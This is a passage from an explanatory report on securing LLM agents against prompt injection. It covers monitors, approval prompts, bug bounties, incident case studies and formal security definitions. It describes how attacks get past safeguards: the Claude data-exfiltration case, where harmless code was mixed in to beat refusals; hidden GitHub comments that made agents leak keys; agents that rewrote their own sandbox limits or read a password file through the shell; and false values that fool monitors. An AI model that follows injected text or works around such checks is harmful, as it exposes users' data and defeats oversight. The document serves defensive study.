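| Prudentia, which also plans around the policy | 59.1% |

By this measure, tracking data saves work. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and Prudentia is their own extension of FIDES, but the argument is sound for any company that would otherwise ask an employee to approve each email. It matters less to a company that would let the assistant send email unsupervised.

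### An adaptive attack on a runtime monitor

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong against fixed attacks, and most published results for runtime monitors also come from fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by researchers at LaunchSafe, tests whether Progent also fails when attacks are adapted to it.

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permissions. Ordinary code does the checking, but an LLM writes the permissions for each task and can extend them as the agent learns more. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at that LLM by describing the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the permissions. They tested the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites against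 every injection in that suite, and repeated everything three times.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent prevented most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the fixed one. The agent completed fewer of its users' tasks while under attack, 27.1% instead of 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

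This is encouraging but weak evidence. The attack was a single hand-written template that didn't adapt after failures, unlike the automated attacks that beat the filters. Its polite wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, which would explain why the attack did worse on Slack. The workspace suite couldn't test Progent because no attack worked there even without a defence. The researchers didn't try an attack that uses only permitted tools, which is the obvious way around a monitor. A reply that gives its recipient another customer's data would pass a monitor that doesn't also track the data. LaunchSafe is building its own products on this type of defence, but its researchers state most of these limits themselves.

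### Approval, sandboxes, credentials and spending limits

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs a forbidden combination of abilities. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that people are bad at judging permission requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

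The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own computers. But people also approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. An employee who has to approve every reply the email assistant writes may do no better, and may be unable to see hidden characters. This is also a problem for Kolluri and colleagues' security results, which assume that a person reviews and stops any action that comes from an injection.

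Asking users for approval less often, and about more important things, may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety. Prudentia can ask a person to vouch for a whole email instead of approving ten actions based on it. This avoids nine interruptions, but one careless click allows all ten actions.

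Anthropic replaced most requests with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so this wasn't an adaptive test of the new ones. The classifier is itself a model making a judgement, so it lowers the chance of harm without setting a firm limit. Willison accepts that it is better than constant requests, but doubts that it could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of running the tests.

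**Sandboxes** restrict the files, programs and networks that an agent's code can reach. They work well against an agent that runs harmful code, but do much less for the email assistant, which can cause harm through the tools it is supposed to use. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a sandbox around an agent that analyses databases protects the surrounding systems, but the agent can still reveal confidential data in its answers. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the restrictions. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that some agents' output had redefined the limits of their own sandbox. In Google's Antigravity, the file-reading tools would not open a file of passwords, so the model read it with a shell command.

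Fogel recommends **short-lived credentials**, which expire after a few minutes or hours, to limit what a compromised agent can do. They would probably have helped Cline, where someone used a stolen credential about a week after the flaw became public. They don't stop an attack carried out while the credential is valid. The invoice email attack takes only a few seconds and steals no credential, because the assistant uses its own.

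**Spending limits** cap the cost of an attack. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict limits, so that a thief can't run up a large bill. For the email assistant, the equivalent might be a maximum refund or a maximum number of emails per hour. Neither limit does much to protect confidentiality, since a single email can contain a whole customer list. An attacker can also stay below the limit, or use it up so that the assistant stops working for everyone else.

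### What real products use

The clearest public examples are products that restrict one way for data to leave. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which limits the network requests a prompt injection could use to send data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still reach the model and affect its answers. The mode is optional, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it is meant for people at higher risk because it makes the product less useful. Willison approves of the design but concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined data thief.

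Requiring approval before a model acts is also common. Kolluri and colleagues note that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read on its own but asks before making other tool calls. Anthropic has moved away from asking for approval with its classifier, and the health company Garner Health has made the classifier mode the default for all 550 employees. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use sandboxes and simplified interfaces to live systems.

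There is much less public evidence of products that track data as CaMeL and FIDES do. One reason may be that a team can add Progent to an existing agent but has to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* mentions a deployed form of FIDES in which unlabeled data counts as trusted. If a team connected the email assistant's inbox to it and forgot to label the emails, the monitor would treat the invoice email as trusted.

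## How does a team decide that an application is secure enough to release?

Testing the assistant with one hostile email before it goes live would expose a missing label like that. A careful release decision starts with the threat model. Testers then attack the application, and the team lists what they found and fixes what it can. Finally, a named person accepts or rejects the residual risk.

### The decision for the email assistant

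Suppose the team has limited `search_inbox` and `look_up_customer` to the sender's own data and wants the assistant to reply without supervision. The team's threat model assumes an attacker who can send any number of emails but can't log in. The red team works with the same access, but is also given the code and the developer's instructions, because real attackers will have far more time to work them out.

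The testers should examine what each tool will do for a stranger as well as what the model will say. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug-bounty company Intigriti earned over $50,000 in a few weekends by finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of the chatbots would email a chat transcript on request. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that a chatbot treated the request as a genuine customer's, then got it to send a phishing email from the company's trusted address.

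The red team might return with the three findings below. They are illustrative, and the figures are invented.

| Finding | Likelihood | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger forges Maria Lopez's address, sets a different reply address and receives her order history | High: 50 of 50 attempts worked | High: a stranger gets a customer's data | Don't release until the code verifies senders and replies only to the address on record |
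| A persuasive email makes the assistant promise a refund | Medium: 3 of 100 | Medium: the company may have to pay | Hold replies that mention refunds for an employee, retest, then accept what remains |
| Hostile text keeps a complaint out of the morning summary | Medium: 12 of 100 | Low: someone answers late | Accept, but have the code list every subject line under the summary |

The counts measure how often an attempt works. The likelihood of an incident also depends on how many people try, which a red team can't measure. More people will probably try for a refund than try to hide their own complaint.

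The number of findings is a poor guide to how thorough a test was. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many findings can be one attack repeated, and that training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack. The team should group its findings by cause, so that fifty differently worded emails that all exploit the unchecked reply address count as one problem with one repair.

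Checking a repair is harder when the flaw appears only some of the time. Suppose a developer rewrites the instructions to stop the refund promises, sends the same email 20 more times and sees no failure. If the rewrite had done nothing and the attempts were independent, the chance of that result would still be

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Bringing this chance down to 5% takes about 100 clean attempts, and even then the developer has tested only one wording. The forged address is easier to deal with because its fix is a few lines of ordinary code, which a reviewer can read to see why the attack no longer works.

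The person who accepts the remaining risk needs the authority to delay the launch and should answer for any losses. For the refunds, that could be the head of customer support. The written acceptance might require the company to honour mistaken promises of up to $100 and to turn off automatic replies after five mistaken promises in a month. It might also expire after six months, because an exception made for a small trial can easily become permanent without an expiry date.

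This person cannot fairly accept every risk. The company pays for a mistaken refund, but Lopez bears much of the harm if a stranger gets her address, and nobody asked for her consent. That is a reason to require a fix for the leak even if its expected cost to the company is low.

### What counts as a vulnerability?

Some security teams wouldn't call the missing complaint a vulnerability. The most concrete published criteria for what counts as one are in the rules of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because the rules determine who gets money.

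In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme, for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Anthropic runs a bounty for its infrastructure and code under a policy dated May 2026, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* separately covers jailbreaks. Google announced its current programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, uses a separate table of severity ratings.

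| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays if an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and causes harm or a leak | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Not named in the policy, which excludes "model content and responses" | Excluded from the main bounty; up to $35,000 in the separate one for techniques that work across many harmful questions |
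| Google | Pays according to the effect, such as leaked data or changes to a victim's account | Excluded |
| Microsoft | Pays only if the attack affects someone other than the attacker | Not eligible for this bounty if they only produce harmful content, though researchers can report them |

SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's AI bug bounty. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's own examples of a qualifying bug, an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The two reports are compatible if Google excludes injections that change only what the model writes and pays for those that do something to the victim, in which case the invoice email would qualify.

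Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounties. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to others hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, but they don't show that jailbreaks are harmless, since a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice is still a problem for the company, whichever department handles it.

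Microsoft rates an injection by what it does to other users. It is Critical if it can steal someone's data or act with their privileges without any interaction from them, and Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft does not count getting a product to reveal its developer instructions as a vulnerability, although OWASP includes hidden context exposure among its ten risks. Both positions are reasonable, because the instructions matter little unless a developer has put a password in them or relied on their secrecy.

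OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes flaws that a persistent attacker could use. An injection that works 3% of the time is far below the threshold, but an attacker who makes 23 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The published rules don't specify whether a batch of emails counts as one attack. The email assistant's team has no reason to copy the threshold, since it can repeat its own tests as often as it likes.

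### A report that Anthropic rejected, then accepted

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes a way to steal data through Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in October 2025. The victim asks Claude to analyse a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude collects the user's data, which can include past conversations, and saves it in a file. It then uses the attacker's access key to upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's network settings allow the upload because it goes to Anthropic's servers. One upload could carry 30 megabytes.

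The attack succeeded early on, but Claude then began to refuse, especially when the key was in plain text. Rehberger had to mix in harmless code to make the instructions look innocent.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. According to the timeline in *Claude Pirate* on his own site, Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger thought it was a security vulnerability and published the details. Anthropic then confirmed that such data theft was in scope and that it should not have closed the report. It blamed a "process hiccup", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

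Rehberger had the better argument. Although the model's behaviour was the cause, a stranger obtained someone's files, which is a loss of confidentiality. Anthropic could fairly reply that its documentation had warned of the risk and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. But a user may not recognise an upload to Anthropic's servers as theft, or may not react before it finishes.

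Anthropic accepted the report, but the technical problem remained. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor used the same route against another product, Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Anthropic's policy still excludes "model content and responses", so an employee sorting reports in a hurry could make the same mistake again.

Vendors also reject reports because they expect another control to handle the problem. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry an injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor replied that this was not a security issue because its Workspace Trust feature should mitigate the attack. That feature asks users whether they trust a folder before they work in it, so the protection depends on how well they can judge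 a stranger's files.

### Identifiers and scores for flaws that come and go

Once a company accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, it can request a CVE number. The CVE record lists the affected product and versions. This format suits a defect that is either present in a version or absent, but it has no standard field for an attack's success rate, such as three times in 100. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic behaviour, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

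Vendors sometimes assign CVEs to flaws in these products, but the practice is uneven. Forkast lists four for Microsoft's Copilot products in July 2026, including a flaw in Outlook's assistant that allowed tampering and scored 6.3 out of 10. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that read reports and proposed code changes on GitHub. Guan put instructions in a title, an issue or a hidden comment, and the agents gave up access keys. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, the same amount its current policy sets for reports that lead only to a documentation change. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called its flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

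None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Software that scans for known flaws therefore had nothing to look for, and customers who had locked their systems to an older version might never have learned they were exposed.

The companion catalogue, CWE, describes types of weakness instead of individual flaws. It has had an entry for untrusted input in LLM prompts (CWE-1427) since 2024, and has another for failing to check a model's output (CWE-1426). Older categories remain in use. This year, Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-42895 Microsoft Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* described a Copilot flaw as ordinary command injection. The OWASP GenAI Security Project now maps its ten risks to CWE entries, which should help teams label findings consistently.

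Severity scores usually come from CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. Intigriti argues that CVSS works for an injection that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's order, because confidentiality is lost, but not for harmful content. In CVSS 4.0, an assessor can record that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and may take several attempts, which lowers the score. But this field has only two settings, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 10,000 attempts can get the same score.

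OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents. According to Spektion, a security vendor, it combines the CVSS base score with a score for the agent's risk, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for defences already in place. The agent's risk score has ten factors, such as how independently the agent acts and how many tools it can call. The project was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

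One of those factors is non-determinism, which *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of the system, describes as whether a flaw appears inconsistently, making it harder to detect. Inconsistency therefore counts towards a higher AIVSS score, whereas it can lower a CVSS score and disqualify a report from OpenAI's bounty. Each approach makes some sense, because an unreliable flaw is less useful to an attacker per attempt but also harder for the team to find and confirm as fixed.

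A single score hides this conflict, so the team would do better to record the number of attempts and successes, the model version and the exact input beside any score it uses. OWASP itself includes a caveat about treating ordinal ratings, which only rank things, as measurements. A finding with a score of 8 should probably come before one with a score of 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

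### Who must fix it?

At least two companies could help prevent the invoice email attack. The model's maker could train the model to ignore the planted instruction more often, and the company that built the assistant could block `send_email` from sending to outsiders. If the builder sells the assistant to other businesses, those businesses also decide which mailboxes to connect and which approvals to turn off.

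Published terms divide responsibility roughly this way, though they are clearer about what a vendor won't cover than about who will. Microsoft's Copilot bounty refers researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, and excludes vulnerabilities in applications that users create. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it changes files without asking. Anthropic's policy holds the user who turned on this mode responsible if other software on the computer then runs those files.

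That is fair when the user understands the choice and could reasonably have made another, but less fair when the vendor makes the risky setting the default or the user has no practical way to notice an attack. A commentary that ThreatCluster reposted accuses AI vendors of calling flaws "expected behavior" and at most adding a warning to the documentation, though it concedes that vendors can't fully fix prompt injection. The complaint is strongest where a vendor could have limited the damage in ordinary code, as with an upload that accepts any account's key.

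For the findings in the table, the builder has to fix the reply address, because only its code chooses where replies go. It can ask the model's maker for a model that resists the refund email better, but it can't wait for one, since no maker promises to eliminate the problem. In practice, the builder is responsible for whatever risk remains, because it decided to connect an unreliable component to a tool that sends mail. In its contract with the maker, the builder can still ask for notice before a model changes, continued access to the old version while it retests, and prompt warning of attacks on other customers.

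### Tests that justify a release without guaranteeing it

Even a well-run release decision depends on tests that cover a tiny share of what could happen. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that practices such as red teaming have made claims about AI safety acceptable without providing the guarantees those claims suggest.

Spelda and Stritecky begin their argument with alignment training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They describe this as a way to adapt a model to a purpose, such as following instructions. It would guarantee safety only if the preferences removed every unsafe capability. There are too many capabilities for people to cover, even if their judgements were consistent and the model learned from them correctly.

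Red teaming can find some of the remaining gaps but not all of them. Here they borrow an argument that Symons and Horner made about ordinary software. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no decisions has

$$2^{60} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$$

possible paths, and at a million tests a second it would take more than 36,000 years to try them all. Testers therefore infer a program's reliability from a sample, which requires an assumption about how errors are distributed among the paths they didn't try. An LLM's possible inputs are far more numerous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ sequences just ten tokens long.

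Spelda and Stritecky also argue that the public and regulators want guarantees, and that companies that can't give them offer routines instead, such as acknowledging the danger, announcing research and reporting red-team exercises. They call this securitisation, a term from security studies for practices that put an organisation in a position to make claims about what is secure. Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, which they read as accepting alignment and red teaming as sufficient. That is a strong reading, because the order required some developers to report their red-team results, which is different from declaring those results good enough.

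One reply is that companies also release ordinary software after imperfect testing. Symons and Horner's argument was about ordinary software, and banks and airlines run programs that nobody has tested on every path. If it were unreasonable to release software without a guarantee, almost no software could reasonably be released.

A team may release an LLM application without a guarantee that it is secure, but it lacks some of the evidence available for ordinary software. Engineers trust a parameterised query because of how the database works, and tests only confirm that the developer used it properly. They can also often remove a defect once they find it, whereas retraining a model against an attack usually just makes the attack less likely to work. Testing a sample of inputs is particularly weak evidence when an attacker can choose the next one.

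How much the criticism affects the email assistant therefore depends on how the assistant is designed. If the only protection is a model that refused 1,000 hostile emails, the team is relying on the kind of inference that Spelda and Stritecky distrust. If ordinary code fixes the recipient and limits the records, the team can review and test that code like any other program. The team then depends on the model's good behaviour mostly for refunds and summaries, where a mistake does less harm.

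Spelda and Stritecky recommend small models trained for one job, partly because there is less to test. They cite a LinkedIn model with 8 billion parameters that matches candidates to jobs. A narrower job would help the email assistant, but a smaller model might not, because it would still read strangers' emails and may resist prompt injections less well than a leading model.

### After release

Because the tests are incomplete, the team needs to know what the assistant does once real customers write to it. Its logs should record the model version, the developer's instructions, every item in the context and where it came from, each tool call, and whether the code allowed it. If an injection works once in 100 attempts, an investigator who reruns it will probably see nothing wrong, so the log may be the only evidence. Microsoft asks researchers who report a problem in its workplace Copilot to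 include the conversation's ID, presumably for a similar reason.

Such logs also contain a second copy of customers' emails and records, which attackers could try to steal. The team should restrict who can read the logs and delete them after a set period.

An application needs retesting when the provider updates the model or when the team gives it new instructions or a new tool. The team can keep every past finding as a permanent test, run each test enough times to detect an occasional failure, and add new attacks, since the provider may have trained the new model on the old ones. The application also needs retesting after the model is trained further on the company's own data. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to break a model's alignment, and even harmless examples could weaken it. A team that trains its assistant on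 polite past replies may unintentionally make it easier to attack.

When something goes wrong, the team has to act before it understands the cause. For the email assistant, an employee on duty should be able to turn off `send_email` and leave the summaries running. The team can then replace any exposed credentials, preserve the logs, work out whose data leaked and tell those customers. The team should practise these steps before launch. Cline's developers quickly removed the workflow that sorted problem reports but didn't properly revoke a publishing credential, which someone used about a week later.

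The team may also have to wait for a supplier to fix a vulnerability. BeyondMachines reports that the security company Varonis told Microsoft on 31 August 2025 about Reprompt, an attack that stole data from the personal version of Copilot after one click on a link. Microsoft patched it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026. A company that depends on someone else's assistant needs its own way to disconnect it while waiting for a patch.

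A team could learn from other companies' incidents, but it has few ways to hear about them. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated incident sharing among the field's most important projects. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but asks them not to reveal that a flaw exists without its written permission. Its jailbreak bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks. Secrecy protects users while a vendor fixes a flaw, and details of a jailbreak for biological weapons may never be safe to publish. Neither reason applies to an ordinary injection that the vendor has already dealt with.

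A company that builds on a model can share more than it usually does. If the invoice email worked, the company could disclose the dates, the model version, the tool involved and the control that failed, without publishing the email. Another support team could then check whether its assistant has the same tool and lacks the same control.

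## Can "secure" be given a precise test?

Companies can compare incidents only if they agree on what counts as an attack, and researchers still disagree about what counts as prompt injection. A precise test also has to distinguish attacks from the useful work an assistant does with strangers' emails. Two papers from 2026 propose such tests. One sets conditions that each of an agent's actions must meet, and the other compares the agent with a hypothetical version of itself that never follows instructions in emails.

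### Harmless instructions, and attacks that contain none

The simplest definition of prompt injection covers any instruction that appears in data. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, attribute a version of it to earlier work that several benchmarks follow, and object that it condemns legitimate requests. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the line "bake at 350°F" is an instruction from an outsider, and the user wants the agent to obey it. (This is a little unfair to the earlier definition. When Siu and colleagues write it as a formula, it also requires that the agent's action doesn't serve the user's task, and the recipe then passes.)

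*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary, the agent should treat the sentence as text to summarise. But if the user has told the agent to do what the document says, it should send the report.

People delegate in this way quite often, for instance when they tell a coding agent to follow a project's setup file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 published defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and judged that 34 can't support tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. Allowing the delegation is risky too. The defence in *Semantic Overlays* (2026) annotates untrusted text for the model, and the only attacks that still succeed are those where someone explicitly told the model to use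 the data as instructions. Adding a prohibition didn't reliably help. In six nearly identical tests, the model was told to follow a procedure but never to produce a certain string, which the procedure would produce. The results split four to two.

Other attacks contain no instruction. In one of Wang and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and the attacker's text adds a false correction to the total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but in the wrong amount. In another case, the user wants a transfer only if the account holds more than $5,000. The recorded balance is $100, but a text field contains a false claim that it is higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to stop data from acting as instructions, because a false value can end up in a tool call that the user requested.

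They tried eight defences on such attacks. Progent, the monitor that checks tool calls against permissions, and MELON both stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. Neither did much better than no defence when the attacker falsified a value or a fact. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might well detect that a text field contradicts the recorded balance. But a monitor that checks only whether a call is permitted would still let the wrong payment through.

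Detectors have a similar weakness. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) gives the example of DataSentinel, which plants an instruction and flags any input that overrides it. A false claim doesn't override that instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it. Such claims don't always work, however. Planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

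It is hard to say what counts as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues ask whether the term covers exaggerated praise for a product, written to sway a search assistant. If it does, much advertising would also count as an attack. A product team can partly avoid the question by deciding where each value may come from. If the email assistant takes refund amounts only from the order record, a false total in an email can't change them, whether or not the email counts as prompt injection.

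Chang and colleagues describe attacks along nine dimensions instead of looking for one boundary. The dimensions include whether the source is trusted, whether the attack waits for a condition, whether it changes the agent's memory, and whether it changes the agent's choice of tools or only the content of its output. They want anyone who claims a defence works to name the types of attack it covers.

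One of their experiments shows why that would help. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks they took from AgentDojo, but seven succeeded after they rewrote the attacks to stay on the user's topic, wait for a condition and change only content. They had chosen the model partly for its perfect score on the originals, which makes the contrast larger than it would be for a typical model. Still, a team that tested only the original attacks would have had no warning that the rewritten ones could succeed.

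### Contextual security

Siu and colleagues argue that no action is secure or insecure in itself. Security depends on the execution context, which they define as the user's prompt, the agent's actions and their results so far, its memory, the state of the systems around it, the sources that are currently authenticated, and a permission graph. The graph records which people, tools and data stores may access or influence which others. An action is secure in its context if it has four properties:

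| Property | Question about the action | A failure by the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the user's task allowed, and is the agent still working on it? | While answering Lopez, it starts ordering office supplies |
| Action alignment | Does this particular action serve the task? | It opens staff salary records to answer a question about a parcel |
| Source authorization | Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it? | It sends out customers' details because a stranger's email asks for them |
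| Data isolation | May this information go from its source to its destination? | It quotes Lopez's address to another customer |

The main example is a request to delete the file with ID 13. If a logged-in user makes the request while clearing out old files, the deletion serves the task and the instruction comes from an authenticated source. If the same words arrive in a document while the agent is doing something else, the deletion doesn't serve the task and the source isn't authenticated. A filter on the phrase "delete file" can't distinguish these cases, so it either blocks the user's clean-up along with the attack or allows both.

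The same framework defines the familiar attacks separately. In an indirect prompt injection, an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's task. In a direct injection, the user's request conflicts with the developer's instructions. A jailbreak has an aim that the agent should refuse in every context.

To check the four properties, a monitor would need five oracle functions. An oracle here is an imaginary function that always gives the right answer. Cryptographers use a similar approach when they first specify an ideal service and then build something that approximates it. One oracle identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for an action, and another traces each input to its sources. The other three determine what the user's prompt asks for, whether the agent's actions so far serve that aim, and whether the next action does.

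Nobody can yet build these exactly. A model's output depends to some degree on everything in its context, so researchers can't cleanly separate the input that caused an action from the rest. They can inspect the model's attention or estimate each input's influence, but Siu and colleagues consider both methods coarse. The three judgements about aims depend on meaning. A second LLM can make them, but it may be inconsistent, and an attacker can try to fool it too. Users also make vague requests, so even a perfect judge might not find one correct aim.

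Approximations can still be useful. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which two defences that roughly check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task cut attack success by 86% and 88%. Defences that only mark the data or repeat the user's prompt cut it by at most 28%. One of the first two also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so an adaptive attacker would probably narrow the gap between the two kinds of defence.

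The formal definition has a flaw that a team should know about before copying it. Write $T$ for task alignment, $A$ for action alignment, $S$ for "every source behind the action is authenticated" and $D$ for data isolation. The definition then requires

$$T \land A \land (S \lor A) \land D$$

The part in brackets tests source authorization. Siu and colleagues added "or $A$" so that an agent may follow a recipe from a stranger's website when doing so serves the task. But the definition already requires $A$, and the part in brackets is true whenever $A$ holds, so source authorization never affects the result.

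In the paper's example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page says to "use payment method ending in 9876". The paper calls following that instruction a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. But the formula allows it unless the permission graph forbids it. One fix would be to accept an outsider's instruction only where the user has delegated that choice. The website could then set the oven temperature but not the payment method.

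Siu and colleagues derived the four properties from attacks in 87 papers and don't claim that the list is complete. They describe one kind of failure that the properties don't cover, in which an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the whole repository public. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

### Noninterference, declassification and relative security

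Noninterference, a computer security property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the system's secrets. The test compares two runs in which the attacker sends the same emails and only the secret data differ. The system fails if the attacker can tell the runs apart.

A useful assistant fails the noninterference test even on simple requests. Suppose Lopez asks when her parcel will arrive, and her record lists Tuesday in one run and Friday in the other. The assistant answers correctly both times, but the replies differ, which violates noninterference.

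Declassification relaxes the rule with a policy that specifies what the system may release, such as the delivery date on the sender's own order. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that someone has to write such a policy for every task, and that the policy describes what an agent may release but does not separate out what an injection adds. The first objection is weak for the email assistant, which has one narrow job, but strong for a general assistant that gets a different task with each request.

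Dongol proposes relative security instead. The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and running those steps early. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets through these early steps. In earlier work, Dongol and others called a program relatively secure if running steps early leaks nothing that the program wouldn't leak anyway. For an LLM agent, obeying an injected instruction takes the place of running steps early.

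The theory covers agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted content, as in the plan-then-execute pattern. Dongol compares each one with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker's inputs are the same, the secrets differ and the attacker sees something different. Each leak therefore involves two values of the secret that the attacker can tell apart. An agent is relatively secure if

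$$\{\text{pairs of secrets the real agent leaks}\} \subseteq \{\text{pairs of secrets the reference agent leaks}\}$$

The attacker may send the reference agent different emails from the ones that fooled the real agent. The test is whether some honest use of the assistant would have revealed the same information.

### Small agents as test cases

Dongol tries the definition on 25 small agents, each of which isolates one mechanism.

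In *Leaky Summariser*, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, although the plan never uses it. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows this instruction, the attacker's server receives one request when the number is 1111 and a different one when it is 2222. The real agent isn't relatively secure, because it can let the attacker tell these two numbers apart, while the reference agent can't because it never fetches anything.

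*Fenced Summariser* is the same agent with a fence, which is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools at a certain point. Here the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try the injected call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. Alice gets her summary either way, because the plan didn't need the tool.

*Meeting Reply* shows why the attacker may use different emails. Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker sends an email that says "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent sends it. This agent fails noninterference, as it would even without the attack, but it satisfies relative security because the attacker could have got the same calendar by requesting a meeting.

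In *Reset Code*, the agent also holds a private code left over from another task, and the attacker's email asks for it. No honest email would make the reference agent send that code, so relative security fails. A verdict can also be narrow. *Meeting Reply* passes for the one injection that Dongol modelled, but giving the agent one more secret makes a different injection dangerous.

In two further examples, the agent repeatedly reads an email and sends a reply that Alice has approved. In *Tool Approval*, her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An injected instruction to send her private data can take effect after she approves the reply but before the agent sends it. Sending the data uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she approved.

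In *Call Approval*, Alice approves the exact message. The monitor now allows the injected call only if the private data is identical to her reply. In that case the attacker receives only the approved reply, but one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them learns whether the private data matches the reply, which could matter if the data is a yes or no. Dongol therefore proves the agent secure against the first attacker and insecure against the second.

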